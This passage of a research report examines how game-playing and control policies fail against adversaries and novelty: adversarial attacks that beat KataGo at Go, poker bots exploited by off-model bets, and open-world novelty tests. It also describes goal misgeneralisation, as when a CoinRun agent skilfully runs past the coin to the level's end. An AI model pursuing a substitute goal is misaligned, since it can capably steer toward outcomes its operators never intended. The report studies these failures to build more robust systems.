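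After about 500 days of V100 time, this adversary was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the undefended program. It then stopped improving, and at 4,096 visits it won only 4%. Another separately trained adversary, which opened by passing for several moves, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. *Iterated adversarial training* explains that when KataGo plays White, it could win immediately by answering the first pass with its own, but a default setting forbids this. Tseng and colleagues expect that with the setting off, training would have produced some other ring attack.

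The nine rounds also made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At equal search it lost 66% of its games to the network it started from, though it remained far stronger than any human. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger losses for simulated walking robots. After policies were trained against the strongest possible small distortions of what the robot observes, their reward in undisturbed conditions fell by 32% to 72%, depending on the robot. Those adversaries distorted observations rather than playing a game, so the figures can't be applied to opponents, but they suggest that losses elsewhere may not be as small as in Go.

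### A different kind of network

If Wu was right that the convolutional network caused the miscounted liberties, a transformer might not make the same error. Tseng and colleagues trained the first strong transformer Go program by self-play, using 563 days of V100 time. It reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and with about twice as many it won two of three games against professionals.

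The original cyclic adversary, with no further training, still won 2.5% of games against the transformer program at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. This attack took a lot of compute relative to its target. The fine-tuning alone used 409 days of V100 time, about 73% of the compute used to train the transformer program, or 467% including the original adversary's training. But the transformer program had very little training by KataGo's standards, so almost any attack would look large by this measure.

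The researchers also trained a small convolutional program in the same way for comparison. The adversary that had learned to beat the transformer beat this program too, so the weakness it exploited wasn't specific to transformers. In both programs, vulnerability to the ring attack appeared early and generally grew as the program became stronger. Tseng and colleagues mention other work from about the same time on a network that combines the two designs. That network did better on a set of ring positions than a purely convolutional network of similar size, but it was still vulnerable.

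### Why the fixes didn't generalise

To a human player, all these rings are the same problem, solved by capturing the small group inside before the ring is captured. The programs seem to have learned something narrower. Wu explained why he thinks so in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research on a discussion forum. Rings differ in size, in how solidly their stones connect, in whether the group inside is alive, in how many liberties each side has, and in other ways that can combine into a great many cases. Ordinary capturing fights are just as varied, but they come up all the time in self-play. Rings are rare, and too little of what the network learns from ordinary fights carries over to them. An adversary finds one or two of the resulting flaws, more or less at random, and once it is winning, its training does not push it to find others. If Wu is right, training on that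 adversary's games repairs only the flaws that adversary used.

Wu gives a different account of the gift attack. The exact version of the superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and the shape the adversary uses comes up in normal games where the gift is harmless. When he changed the rule, the network's raw outputs stayed the same. It had apparently learned to ignore the rule, which is almost always correct. The consequences of this flaw appear within two or three moves, so a modest amount of search uncovers it, whereas a ring can be lost many moves before the capture.

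Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the underlying cause, because the ring attack works on several programs and two types of network, and those programs were all trained in the style of AlphaZero. A program that only plays an opponent of equal strength that chooses moves exactly as it does may have little incentive to explore. It can settle on a way of judging groups that works well against itself but fails badly on rings.

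In one of the professional games, Ryan Li beat the transformer program after choosing a notoriously difficult corner opening, which the program misplayed. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness until its developers added positions from that opening to the training by hand. The transformer program's training didn't include them. That two different networks had the same gap after similar self-play slightly supports the suspicion that self-play is the cause, although one game can't prove much. About 14% of KataGo's self-play games now start from unusual positions that people have supplied, so its training is no longer pure self-play. The researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would escape the problem, or that the cause lies in deep learning generally.

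### Could enough training make attacks impractical?

There is a reasonable case that more training could remove the weakness. Repairing a known flaw takes little computing compared with finding one. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 days of V100 GPU time, about 18 times the 282 days spent training the victims. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a program might be fully defended by training it against a large enough collection of attacks, and that the obstacle is how slowly they can produce new ones. A faster way to produce attacks would help defenders. The defences also made attacks less reliable when the program searched deeply.

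| KataGo network attacked | Adversary | Games it won (KataGo's visits) | New training for this attack, in V100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | Original ring | 97% (4,096), 72% (10 million) | 2,223 |
| December 2023 | Fine-tuned ring | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 1,098 |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 293 |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 1,005 |
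| After nine rounds | Separately trained | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 1,237 |

The last row is the best result for the defence. An outsider spent more than 1,200 days of processor time and still hardly ever won at a search depth that takes little computing power. But the ninth adversary shows that a good attack on the same program existed at much deeper search. The two adversaries may have done differently because they started from different points, or because of luck. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred days of V100 time before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search, so a stalled attack is weak evidence that a program is safe.

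The table also doesn't show attacks needing steadily more compute as KataGo trained more. The larger-ring attack on the May 2024 network used the least of the five, because it built on two earlier rounds of training, and the researchers stopped it while it was still improving. It took 293 V100 days, which by their conversion rates is about three weeks on eight A6000 graphics cards. An attacker can reuse old adversaries, just as a defender can keep old training data. The same adversary also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, so part of its success comes from a better attack rather than a worse defence.

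The latest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked was from May 2024. KataGo released larger and stronger networks that same month, but adapting the attack software to them would have taken too much engineering work. Contributors were still repairing blind spots through 2025, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specially trained versions. According to the same page, a small network posted in September 2025, apparently tuned to beat superhuman opponents, might be "fragile" and play poor moves in some unfamiliar situations. Another small network has too few layers to take in the whole board at once, and is expected to be unusually weak in fights between very large groups, even for a Go network.

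### Training against varied opponents

If the weakness comes from training against an identical copy, training should include different and, ideally, hostile opponents. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, did this on a large scale in 2019 and reached grandmaster level. It trained in a "league" of agents. *Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis by Ding (2026), describes three kinds of member. Main agents play themselves and past versions of all other members. Main exploiters train to beat the main agents, much as the Go adversaries trained to beat KataGo. League exploiters train against all past members to find weaknesses they share. The main agents keep learning from their games against the exploiters, so they should correct any weakness an exploiter finds during training.

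Simpler versions of the idea keep a pool of old policies and vary how they choose opponents from it. Fictitious play picks an old copy at random. The double oracle method plays every policy in the pool against every other, finds the mixture that would be hardest to beat within the pool, and draws opponents from it. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods and plain self-play on the two-against-two battles of competitive Pokémon, in which each player brings a team of six creatures and both choose their moves at the same time.

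In the study's results for one fixed team, three policies beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A fictitious-play policy that began by imitating human games lost 17–83 to a fictitious-play policy trained from scratch. The second policy lost 38–62 to a double-oracle policy, which lost 17–83 to the first. Ranking the policies by average results therefore cannot show which is safest against an unknown opponent.

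Angliss and colleagues then froze the strongest policy for each number of training teams (1, 3, 10 and 30). The four policies covered all three training methods. Against each one they trained an exploiter, starting from a network that imitates human players. After 3 million training steps, all the exploiters were winning close to 100% of games. Yet the best single-team policy had beaten an intermediate human player in all five games and had won games against a world championship qualifier, though strong players could also adapt and beat it after enough games in a row.

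Ding, who also tested a league, reports similar results from Street Fighter, a one-on-one fighting game. The league produced the highest-rated policies overall, but took roughly 14 times as much training as a simple method in which two policies learn side by side. Exploiters still beat the league's policy 94% of the time, and beat the other methods' policies 88% to 100% of the time. People could also beat the policies fairly consistently by holding a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moment.

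These tests are limited evidence against league training, because none of the policies was superhuman, and in Street Fighter most of them could lose to the game's built-in opponents. A league as large as AlphaStar's might do better, and Tseng and colleagues list such methods among the most promising routes for Go, along with methods that aim directly at unexploitable play. Still, the tests show that a varied pool of opponents can make a policy stronger without making it hard to exploit. The drone pursuers' high catch rates against their own pool are therefore little evidence of how they would do against an evader trained solely to beat them.

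### With and without a copy of the policy

All the trained attacks on Go programs assume that the attacker can practise against the program it is trying to beat. Wang and colleagues, and later Tseng and colleagues, let the attacker query the victim's network but not read its weights. An attacker who has the weights can always win half its games without training, by using a copy of the victim to choose its moves.

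An attacker with a copy of the policy has an advantage mostly because it goes last. Repairing the policy against a known attack takes relatively little compute. The final defensive round took 85 days of V100 time, while the adversary that then beat the resulting policy took 1,005. But the attacker can take as long as it needs to find one flaw in a fixed policy. Wu could repair KataGo because the researchers told him what they had found. A hostile attacker would have no reason to do that, and if the first use of the attack decides the outcome, the repair comes too late. Tseng and colleagues suggest programs that keep updating while an adversary is still learning to exploit them. An adversary with a stolen copy could train against that unobserved, so this would help only if it had to learn against the live program.

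An attacker without a copy of the target can train against something similar and hope that the attack carries over. In Go this has worked unevenly. The ninth adversary from the nine rounds never trained against the December 2023 network, yet it won 66% of games against it at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. That network was closely related to the one the adversary had trained against, since both came from the same KataGo training. In the other direction, the attack trained on the December 2023 network won only 5% of games. The gift adversary won no games against the undefended 2022 network or the transformer, even when they used only four visits a move.

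People can transfer attacks more flexibly, as Pelrine, the team's Go expert, had already shown. *Human games* reports that he won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. After studying the adversaries' games, he also tried the newer attacks by hand. The ring attack on the transformer was the easiest, and he won with it at 65,536 visits. With the larger ring, he beat the December 2023 network on his third attempt at 4,096 visits, but the narrower attack that Tseng and colleagues had first trained against that network took him more than 20 attempts at only 512 visits. The gift attack worked at one visit and failed at 256 and 512. Keeping a policy secret therefore probably gives more protection when its flaws are narrow and need precise handling than when it has a broad weakness that a person can understand.

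The Go results make an attack without a copy of the policy look easier than it would be at sea, because Pelrine could fail without consequence. A captain trying to learn what makes a patrol boat turn away has to make a real approach each time, which risks a collision and lets the other side watch and retrain the boat. The captain could avoid most of this by building a simulator and training a similar policy to practise against, though it is uncertain how well the lessons would transfer. Recovering a single disabled boat with its policy still on board would remove that uncertainty, and the rest of the fleet would probably be running the same policy.

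## What happens when an opponent makes a move the model left out?

The attacks on KataGo used only moves that its simulator contained. Poker is the clearest case of opponents making moves the model lacks, because the designers of poker programs deliberately left moves out and researchers have measured how much this weakened the programs' play.

Most of this research uses heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. Two players each hold two private cards, and five shared cards are revealed between the four rounds of betting. A player can fold and give up the pot (all the chips bet so far), call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise by any whole number of chips up to everything they have. In the matches described here, each player began every hand with 20,000 chips, and the big blind, a compulsory opening bet, was 100.

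That freedom makes the game enormous. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) puts it at 10 to the power 161 decision points, compared with 10 to the power 13 for a version with fixed bet sizes, which researchers have essentially solved. No computer can visit every point in the larger game even once, so programmers solved a smaller game that grouped similar cards together and allowed only a few bet sizes, mostly fractions or multiples of the pot. An algorithm played this smaller game against itself until it came close to an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. The program looks up its moves in the resulting strategy, called a blueprint, during the match.

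### Rounding the bet

During play, the opponent can still bet any amount. The usual solution was to treat a bet the model left out as a nearby one it included. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker* (2017) points out that this does little harm when a $101 bet is treated as $100, but that the best reply to $150 probably differs a lot from the best reply to either $100 or $200.

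Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon, rounded at random. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition*, gives the rule. Let x be the bet as a fraction of the pot, and let A and B be the listed sizes on either side of it. The program rounds down to A with probability

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

and otherwise rounds up to B. Suppose the pot is 500 chips and the opponent bets 100, so x is 0.2. The nearest listed sizes are no bet at all (A = 0) and a quarter of the pot (B = 0.25). Then f(x) = 0.05 / (0.25 × 1.2), which is one sixth. Five times in six, the program responds as if the opponent had bet 125, and one time in six as if the opponent had bet nothing.

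In both cases the program is now using the wrong pot size. If it matches the bet, the real pot is 700, while the blueprint's pot is 750 or, one time in six, still 500. Errors of this kind grow as the hand continues. If both players put in the full size of the pot in each of the next two rounds, the real pot grows to 2,100 and then 6,300, while the blueprint pot that started at 500 grows to 1,500 and then 4,500.

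### Claudico against the professionals

Four leading specialists, Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk, played 80,000 hands against Claudico at a Pittsburgh casino in April and May 2015. To reduce the role of luck, pairs of players in separate rooms played the same deals with the cards reversed. The humans finished 732,713 chips ahead, or about 92 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb), the usual unit for such margins. The margin was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%.

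Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, describes a hand in which it held an ace and a four of the same suit. It had put in close to 10,000 chips, half its stack, but because it had rounded down one of the opponent's raises, it was following a strategy for a hand in which it had put in about 7,000. It folded. The figures he gives are consistent with the opponent having bet everything. If so, calling would have cost another 10,000 chips for a final pot of 40,000, and Claudico would have needed a 25% chance of winning to break even. If it had put in only 7,000, calling would have cost 13,000 and the break-even chance would have been 32.5%. Against the pair of nines that the opponent held, Claudico would have won about 33% of the time.

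In another hand, the opponent raised by slightly less than the smallest raise in the model. Claudico had about a 3% chance of treating that raise as a call, and this time it did. It then put about three-quarters of its stack into the pot before folding a strong hand.

Ganzfried and Polk reviewed the logs of both hands afterwards and agreed that the plays were reasonable for the pot the blueprint assumed. Polk considered the mismatch between the assumed and actual pot Claudico's biggest weakness. Each mistake was unlikely, but an opponent who knows about the rounding can keep making bets that could cause one. Adding bet sizes to the model narrows the gaps between them but makes the game larger to solve. Some programs made an otherwise undesirable bet just to bring the pot back to a size in the model.

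Rounding explains only part of Claudico's defeat. The program also made some of its largest bluffs with the wrong cards, and its designers removed those bets partway through the match.

### Where the equilibrium guarantee stops

In a two-player zero-sum game, an exact equilibrium strategy does not lose on average to any opponent, however unusual, if the players take turns in each seat. It needs no information about the opponent, but like the even mix in rock-paper-scissors, it wins less from weak players than it could. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a program to adjust to its opponent's record in earlier hands. In a small poker game, it won about one big blind a hand from deliberately flawed opponents, roughly twice as much as a similar program trained without those opponents or the record.

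But "any opponent" here means any opponent who plays the game that the algorithm solved. The maximum in the formula for exploitability covers only strategies made up of listed moves, so low exploitability doesn't rule out large losses to a player who bets some other amount.

One program tested in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) distinguished every combination of cards but had only four actions in its model: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, and bet everything. An opponent restricted to the same four actions could win at most 90 mbb from it. Lisý and Bowling then wrote a simple attacker with access to the program's strategy. The attacker uses each of the program's actions to work out how likely every possible hand is, then makes the bet that looks best if no more betting follows. With 56 options in the last two rounds, it won 2,403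 mbb, more than three times the 750 mbb a player loses by folding every hand.

The loss of 2,403 mbb is a lower bound, since a better attacker could only win more. Rounding bets at random instead of always to the nearest size reduced the loss to about 1,981 mbb. The attacker still won 1,849 mbb with only seven actions, so it didn't need many unlisted bets.

For the programs that competed in the annual computer poker tournament, however, most of the weakness the attacker found came from grouping cards. One program lost just as much when the attacker used only bets from that program's own list. The four-action program isolates the effect of missing moves, but its list was unusually short.

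### Recomputing the reply

Instead of rounding the bet, a program can work out a new reply to its exact size. This is harder in poker than in Go because the program can't solve the rest of the hand without considering what else the opponent could have done earlier.

Brown and Sandholm show this with a coin toss. Only player 1 sees how the coin landed. She can sell it, which earns her 50 cents if it landed heads and costs her 50 cents if it landed tails. Or she can play, and player 2 guesses the side. A correct guess costs her a dollar and a wrong one earns her a dollar. If he always guesses heads, she sells heads, plays tails and makes 75 cents on average. If he always guesses tails, she plays heads, sells tails and makes 25 cents on average. His best plan is to guess heads a quarter of the time. Playing heads then earns her 75 − 25 = 50 cents on average and playing tails loses her 50 cents,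 the same as selling, so her average winnings are zero.

If the two sale prices are swapped, his best plan is to guess heads three-quarters of the time, although the guessing stage itself has not changed. Similarly, the right reply to a strange bet depends on how much the opponent could have won with each possible hand by making an ordinary bet.

Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm built after Claudico, accounts for this with nested subgame solving. When the opponent makes an unlisted bet, Libratus sets up a new, more detailed game that starts after that bet, with the correct pot. For each hand she might hold, the opponent begins this game with an imaginary choice between playing on and accepting a payment equal to the blueprint's estimate of what that hand would have earned with the best listed bet. Libratus solves the game and plays its own side of the solution. The aim is to make the unlisted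 bet no more profitable for her than a listed one, whatever she holds. Libratus repeats the process if she makes another unlisted bet later in the hand.

If none of the estimated payments is off by more than Δ, the resulting strategy's exploitability is guaranteed to be at most 2Δ higher than the lowest that Libratus could reach by changing its play in those parts of the game. Good estimates seem to need only a small number of sensible bets in the blueprint.

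Earlier methods, including the one Claudico used in the last betting round, skipped the imaginary choice and assumed that the opponent had followed the blueprint up to that point. This often worked well, but recomputing from a false assumption about the opponent can be much worse than following the blueprint. In one test, the blueprint's exploitability was 41 mbb. Recomputing under this assumption raised it to 397, while Brown and Sandholm's best method lowered it to 9.

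They also tested missing moves directly in a smaller form of poker, where players could bet half, three-quarters or all of the pot but the program's model left out the three-quarter bet. The program's exploitability was 1,465 mbb when it rounded that bet to one in its model, and 119 mbb when it recomputed its strategy instead.

### Libratus against the professionals

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists: Les and Kim, who had also faced Claudico, Daniel McCauley, and Jimmy Chou. It won by 147 mbb a hand, a lead of $1,766,250 in chips according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, and it beat each player individually. The probability of such a result by luck was about 0.0002.

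Better handling of strange bets explains only part of the change since 2015. In tests against the strongest earlier program, Libratus's blueprint roughly broke even. Libratus won by 59 mbb when its recomputing was restricted to bet sizes from that program's own list, and by 63 mbb with its full range of bet sizes. Most of that gain must have come from other benefits of recomputing, such as treating each combination of cards separately. The earlier program also didn't look for gaps in the model, so these tests were a mild check of how well Libratus covers them.

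The professionals looked for gaps. Libratus usually couldn't recompute its strategy in the first two betting rounds because too much of the hand lay ahead, so it used a long list of bet sizes there and rounded any other bet to a listed size. Each evening it picked out unlisted bets that the humans had used often and that were far from any listed size. It computed replies overnight and added those ready by morning. This worked because the match lasted 20 days and a bad reply could lose only chips. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) later made it feasible to recompute even early in a hand.

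### When the rules themselves change

Sandholm's company Strategy Robot has since applied related methods to military wargames, but recomputing is easier in poker in one important respect, because the rules define exactly what every bet does. Libratus could therefore build a correct new game immediately after a $150 bet, even though its blueprint had no entry for one. No comparable rules define what happens when a patrol boat meets a rope in the water.

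The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded research on this harder problem through its SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). The programme defined novelties as situations that violate the stated or unstated assumptions in a system's model of the world. According to *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025), the designers of the computer programs, called agents, didn't know in advance what would change, and an agent had to react as soon as the change appeared, without going offline to retrain or collect many examples.

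A SAIL-ON working group sorted novelties into eight levels. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) lists them as objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events. A rope trailing behind the approaching vessel would probably count as a new object, and a captain with orders never to collide would have a new goal.

One test used Monopoly, in which players roll dice to move around a board, buy properties and charge rent, trying to bankrupt one another. A player who owns every property of one colour can build on them and charge far more. Kejriwal and Thomas's simulator can recolour a single property so that its owner can build on it without buying any others. It can also add dice, which changes how often players land on neighbouring properties. These small changes can alter what is worth buying.

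Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, report an independent evaluation of their agent, which had no trained policy. A formula scored the position after each possible action using the current rents, prices and dice probabilities, and the agent updated those numbers when it observed a change. Each trial had 100 games against three simple opponents, and the evaluators introduced one lasting change partway through. The agent won 76.5% of its games before any change.

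| Type of change | Detected (easy, medium, hard) | Games won afterwards (easy, medium, hard) |
|---|---|---|
| New classes of object or action | 40%, 47%, 48% | 71%, 65%, 29% |
| Changed attributes, such as rents | 90%, 90%, 75% | 70%, 94%, 62% |
| Changed positions or colour groups | 52%, 32%, 32% | 75%, 78%, 82% |

With four players, an even share of wins is 25%, so the agent was hardly better than its simple opponents after the hard changes of class. Another team's agent won 43% after the same changes. The evaluators kept the details secret, but a plausible explanation is that the formula could account for a new rent but not for a new kind of thing. The agent detected only about a third of the hard changes to the layout and still won more games than before, perhaps because those changes hurt its opponents more.

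Agents with trained policies did worse at first. In *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games*, Peng, Balloch and Riedl (2021) trained two reinforcement-learning agents to play Monopoly, and the agents won about 48% of games against a hand-written opponent. When the researchers raised the prices of some properties to $1,499 or cut their rents to zero, the win rate fell to about 25%. After retraining, both agents got back to around 50%, and the one with an explicit record of the game's facts and relations recovered significantly faster.

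This recovery took place offline, which the SAIL-ON rules forbid. Peng and colleagues planned for the agent to learn the new rules during play and practise in imaginary games between turns, but they had tested only whether the learned rules could predict the game's next state. The predictions were far better than chance after a few examples but never became perfect. Their system detected 73.8% of the changes that an outside team introduced, with no false alarms.

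People still had a clear advantage over the 11 agents that Gamage and colleagues tested on physics tasks built from the video game Angry Birds. Some agents did well on normal tasks but much worse after a change. The agents that adapted typically took longer than the human players did.

### Strategies that never adapt

Testing strategies that can't adapt shows how much of the damage comes from the change itself. In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) kept a set of strategies fixed and changed the games they played. They used 30 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose to cooperate or defect in each round. Each gets 6 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets nothing. The game isn't zero-sum, but the researchers made it so by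 scoring each player on its share of the result.

The researchers tried 20 changes to the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by 100 had no effect. Giving a lone cooperator 15,200 points and a lone defector 1,110 reversed the ranking in favour of cooperative strategies. Across all the changes, 28 of the 30 strategies scored significantly differently from before. The shares of the players that always cooperate or always defect ranged from about 0.35 to 0.65. The share of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, hardly varied, because copying leaves the two players nearly level almost whatever the payoffs are.

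In poker, the researchers tested ten strategies under five changes. Swapping the players' hands just before they showed them shifted the average share of the money by about 0.09, and forcing players to bet everything or fold in the second betting round shifted it by about 0.07. The other three changes, including a new ranking of hands, had smaller effects. A player that chose its actions at random had the highest average score after the changes. That result reflects its opponents' weakness as much as its own strength, since one of the most elaborate strategies had kept only 24% of the money against it under the normal rules.

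All these strategies were hand-written, and most were crude. The study is therefore better evidence that the effect depends on which rule is changed than of how a strong learned policy would perform.

### What recomputing requires

The patrol boat learned to hold its course because only 5% of simulated captains collided with it. With the same rewards, holding is no longer worthwhile once more than 10% of captains collide. A fixed policy would keep holding even then, but a boat that recomputed its choice could stop holding, without retraining, as soon as it estimated that the collision rate had passed 10%.

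The Monopoly results partly support this. The trained agents lost about half their win rate until they retrained. The agent that recalculated from current rents and prices lost at most 15 percentage points in eight of the nine categories. The tests and opponents differed, so the comparison is rough.

Recomputing, however, needs a correct model of the new situation. The boat can replace 5% with 12% if it is given the new figure, but each observation takes a real encounter. The rope isn't in its model, so there is no figure to update. Even perfect rules are not enough. KataGo had them and searched afresh at every move, but it still lost to the cyclic attack because it misjudged the positions it examined. Libratus avoids much of this problem in the last two betting rounds by calculating to the end of the hand, though it still relies on the blueprint for the imaginary payments.

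Working out a response also takes time. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues had up to three hours for a full game of Monopoly and still looked only one step ahead, because the possible dice rolls, cards and trades multiplied too fast to search further. Two boats 400 metres apart, heading straight for each other at 10 metres a second each, meet in 20 seconds. In that time, a boat might be able to adjust to a change in how often captains give way, if it had already worked out what to do for each value, but it would not have time to discover what a rope does to a propeller.

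## What does a policy do in an unfamiliar situation, and can it tell?

Something on board a boat must detect that the situation is new before the boat can recompute its choice, slow down or call for help. An ordinary learned policy has no part that detects this. It returns an action for every observation, including those that never came up in training.

An unfamiliar situation can make a policy act badly in several ways. The simulated runners fell over when their opponent lay on the ground, while KataGo made bad moves even as it estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. Researchers have also documented policies that still act skilfully but go to the wrong place, and networks whose answers drift towards an average.

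### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways a policy can fail outside its training. It can stop doing anything sensible, or it can stay skilful but pursue the wrong goal, which the paper calls goal misgeneralisation. The main example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the policy still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin.

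The number of coins collected barely reveals the problem, because a character running right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a policy trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained policy was better at staying alive. It did not go after the coin and kept moving right past it.

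Even the description "runs to the right" needed testing. The training method also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimate was highest near the end of the level and that the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to it. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so a policy that followed the critic's estimates would have stopped there, but in all 114 runs that reached the wall, the policy went through it and kept going right.

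The patrol boat could fail in the same way. Suppose the line ran across the narrowest part of the strait in every simulated patrol. A policy that had learned to hold the narrows would have earned the same reward as one that had learned to hold the line. If commanders later moved the line two miles north, the boat might stay at the narrows and avoid other vessels there as skilfully as ever. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable system can reach arbitrarily bad situations while an incompetent one only causes accidents. That ranking is less obvious in a naval crisis, where an accident may start the fighting.

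Ordinary training can leave such mistakes in place, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the substitute goal and the true goal lead to different behaviour in a share α of training levels. A policy that follows the substitute can then lose at most α on average. Training typically stops within some small distance ε of the best possible score, so if α is no larger than ε, it may well stop at the mistaken policy. With α at 0.001 and ε at 0.01, for example, the training score doesn't reveal the mistake. If the goals then diverge in 90% of the levels the policy meets in use, and following the wrong one loses more than 0.5 each time, the average loss exceeds 0.45.

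One proposed remedy is to train on the levels where the policy has the most regret, which is the gap between its score and the best possible score on that level. An adversary that chooses levels this way keeps moving the coin until the policy follows it. In theory, a policy trained to within ε by this method loses at most ε on any mixture of levels the simulator can produce. In experiments, current versions of the method misgeneralised less often than training on randomly varied levels, but still sometimes failed. The guarantee holds only if the reward is correct in those rare levels, and it doesn't cover anything the simulator leaves out.

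### Policies that generalised well

Small changes to training can make a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the policy's behaviour when the coin could be anywhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a stronger case, in which the coin appeared only in the last fifth of each training level but the policy still collected coins placed anywhere. Langosco and colleagues got less encouraging results in a maze experiment, where a simulated mouse looked for cheese that was always somewhere in the upper right corner during training. Widening that area helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

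Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, extends the regret method to opponents. In a laser-tag game and a car race, the method keeps a pool of earlier opponents and, for each one, a store of arenas where the learner had high regret. It then trains the learner on the worst combinations of opponent and arena. Samvelyan tested the finished policies in human-designed arenas and on Formula 1 tracks, none of which had appeared in training, and reports gains in robustness and generality. In the same thesis, Samvelyan searched for weaknesses in TiZero, a strong policy for simulated football, by dividing the pitch into 160 cells according to the position of the ball and looking for the worst starting situation in each. The search found varied situations that TiZero handled badly, including one involving the offside rule.

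In the successful cases, training had already varied the feature that later changed, at least over a narrow range. This was also true of the catamaran that coped with an unbalanced load.

### Drifting towards the average answer

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied networks that label images and text or estimate a quantity from a picture. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs moved towards a constant, which was often close to the best answer the network could give without seeing its input. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of ten kinds of object, that answer is a 10% chance of each. The pattern held across eight datasets and two types of network.

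The explanation is that the signal from an unfamiliar input shrinks as it passes through the network. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights and then adds learned constants. The weights pass on patterns that were common in training, and an unfamiliar input fits those patterns poorly, so by the end mostly the constants are left. Kang and colleagues calculated the output that the constants alone would produce, and it closely matched the best blind answer.

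This might let designers decide in advance what a network does when its input is strange. Kang and colleagues tested the idea with a labelling task that gave 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. One network learned to predict the reward for each option, and the program chose the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common labels, a blind guess scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so abstaining is better. The network abstained more often as the images became noisier. A standard classifier, which had learned only to name the object, almost never abstained. The two scored similarly on familiar images, but the reward-predicting network scored much higher on unfamiliar ones.

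The default could easily be the opposite, as the patrol boat example shows. When 95 in 100 simulated captains gave way, holding course had the better average reward. If the boat's network predicted the reward for each choice, and its predictions drifted towards the averages when it met a vessel unlike any in training, it would hold course by default. With 80 in 100 giving way, it would turn. The averages may also be too favourable to holding, because a boat that learns from its own choices will mostly have held course when holding looked safe.

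It is uncertain whether boats would behave this way. Kang and colleagues tested single decisions and left tasks with many steps, including reinforcement learning, to future work. They also found two exceptions. A model that estimates age from photographs predicted higher ages as they added one kind of speckled noise, perhaps because the uneven texture resembled wrinkles. Images altered to fool a classifier produced a stronger signal than ordinary images, and the outputs moved further from the constant. The second exception matters more here, since an opponent who searches for inputs that mislead a policy may find ones that don't trigger its cautious default.

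### What would count as caution?

In the labelling task, abstaining was safe because the researchers gave it a score of zero. If abstaining had lost more than 3.5 points, guessing would have been the best choice for a policy with no information about the input. A designer who wants caution as the default therefore has to assign a score to doing nothing, and in a confrontation that score depends on what the other side is about to do.

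An air-defence system that holds fire on a strange radar track may let a missile through, and one that fires may shoot down an airliner. Stopping may leave the patrol boat in the other vessel's path with little ability to manoeuvre, even though it seems like a compromise between holding course and turning away. How serious each of these errors is also changes between peacetime and a crisis, but a network's default is based on averages from its training.

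A boat that turns away by default in unfamiliar situations also has the weakness of one that always turns, since a rival can clear the strait just by behaving strangely. Randomising the response would make this tactic less reliable, but the boat would then sometimes make a dangerous choice.

### Asking for help too late

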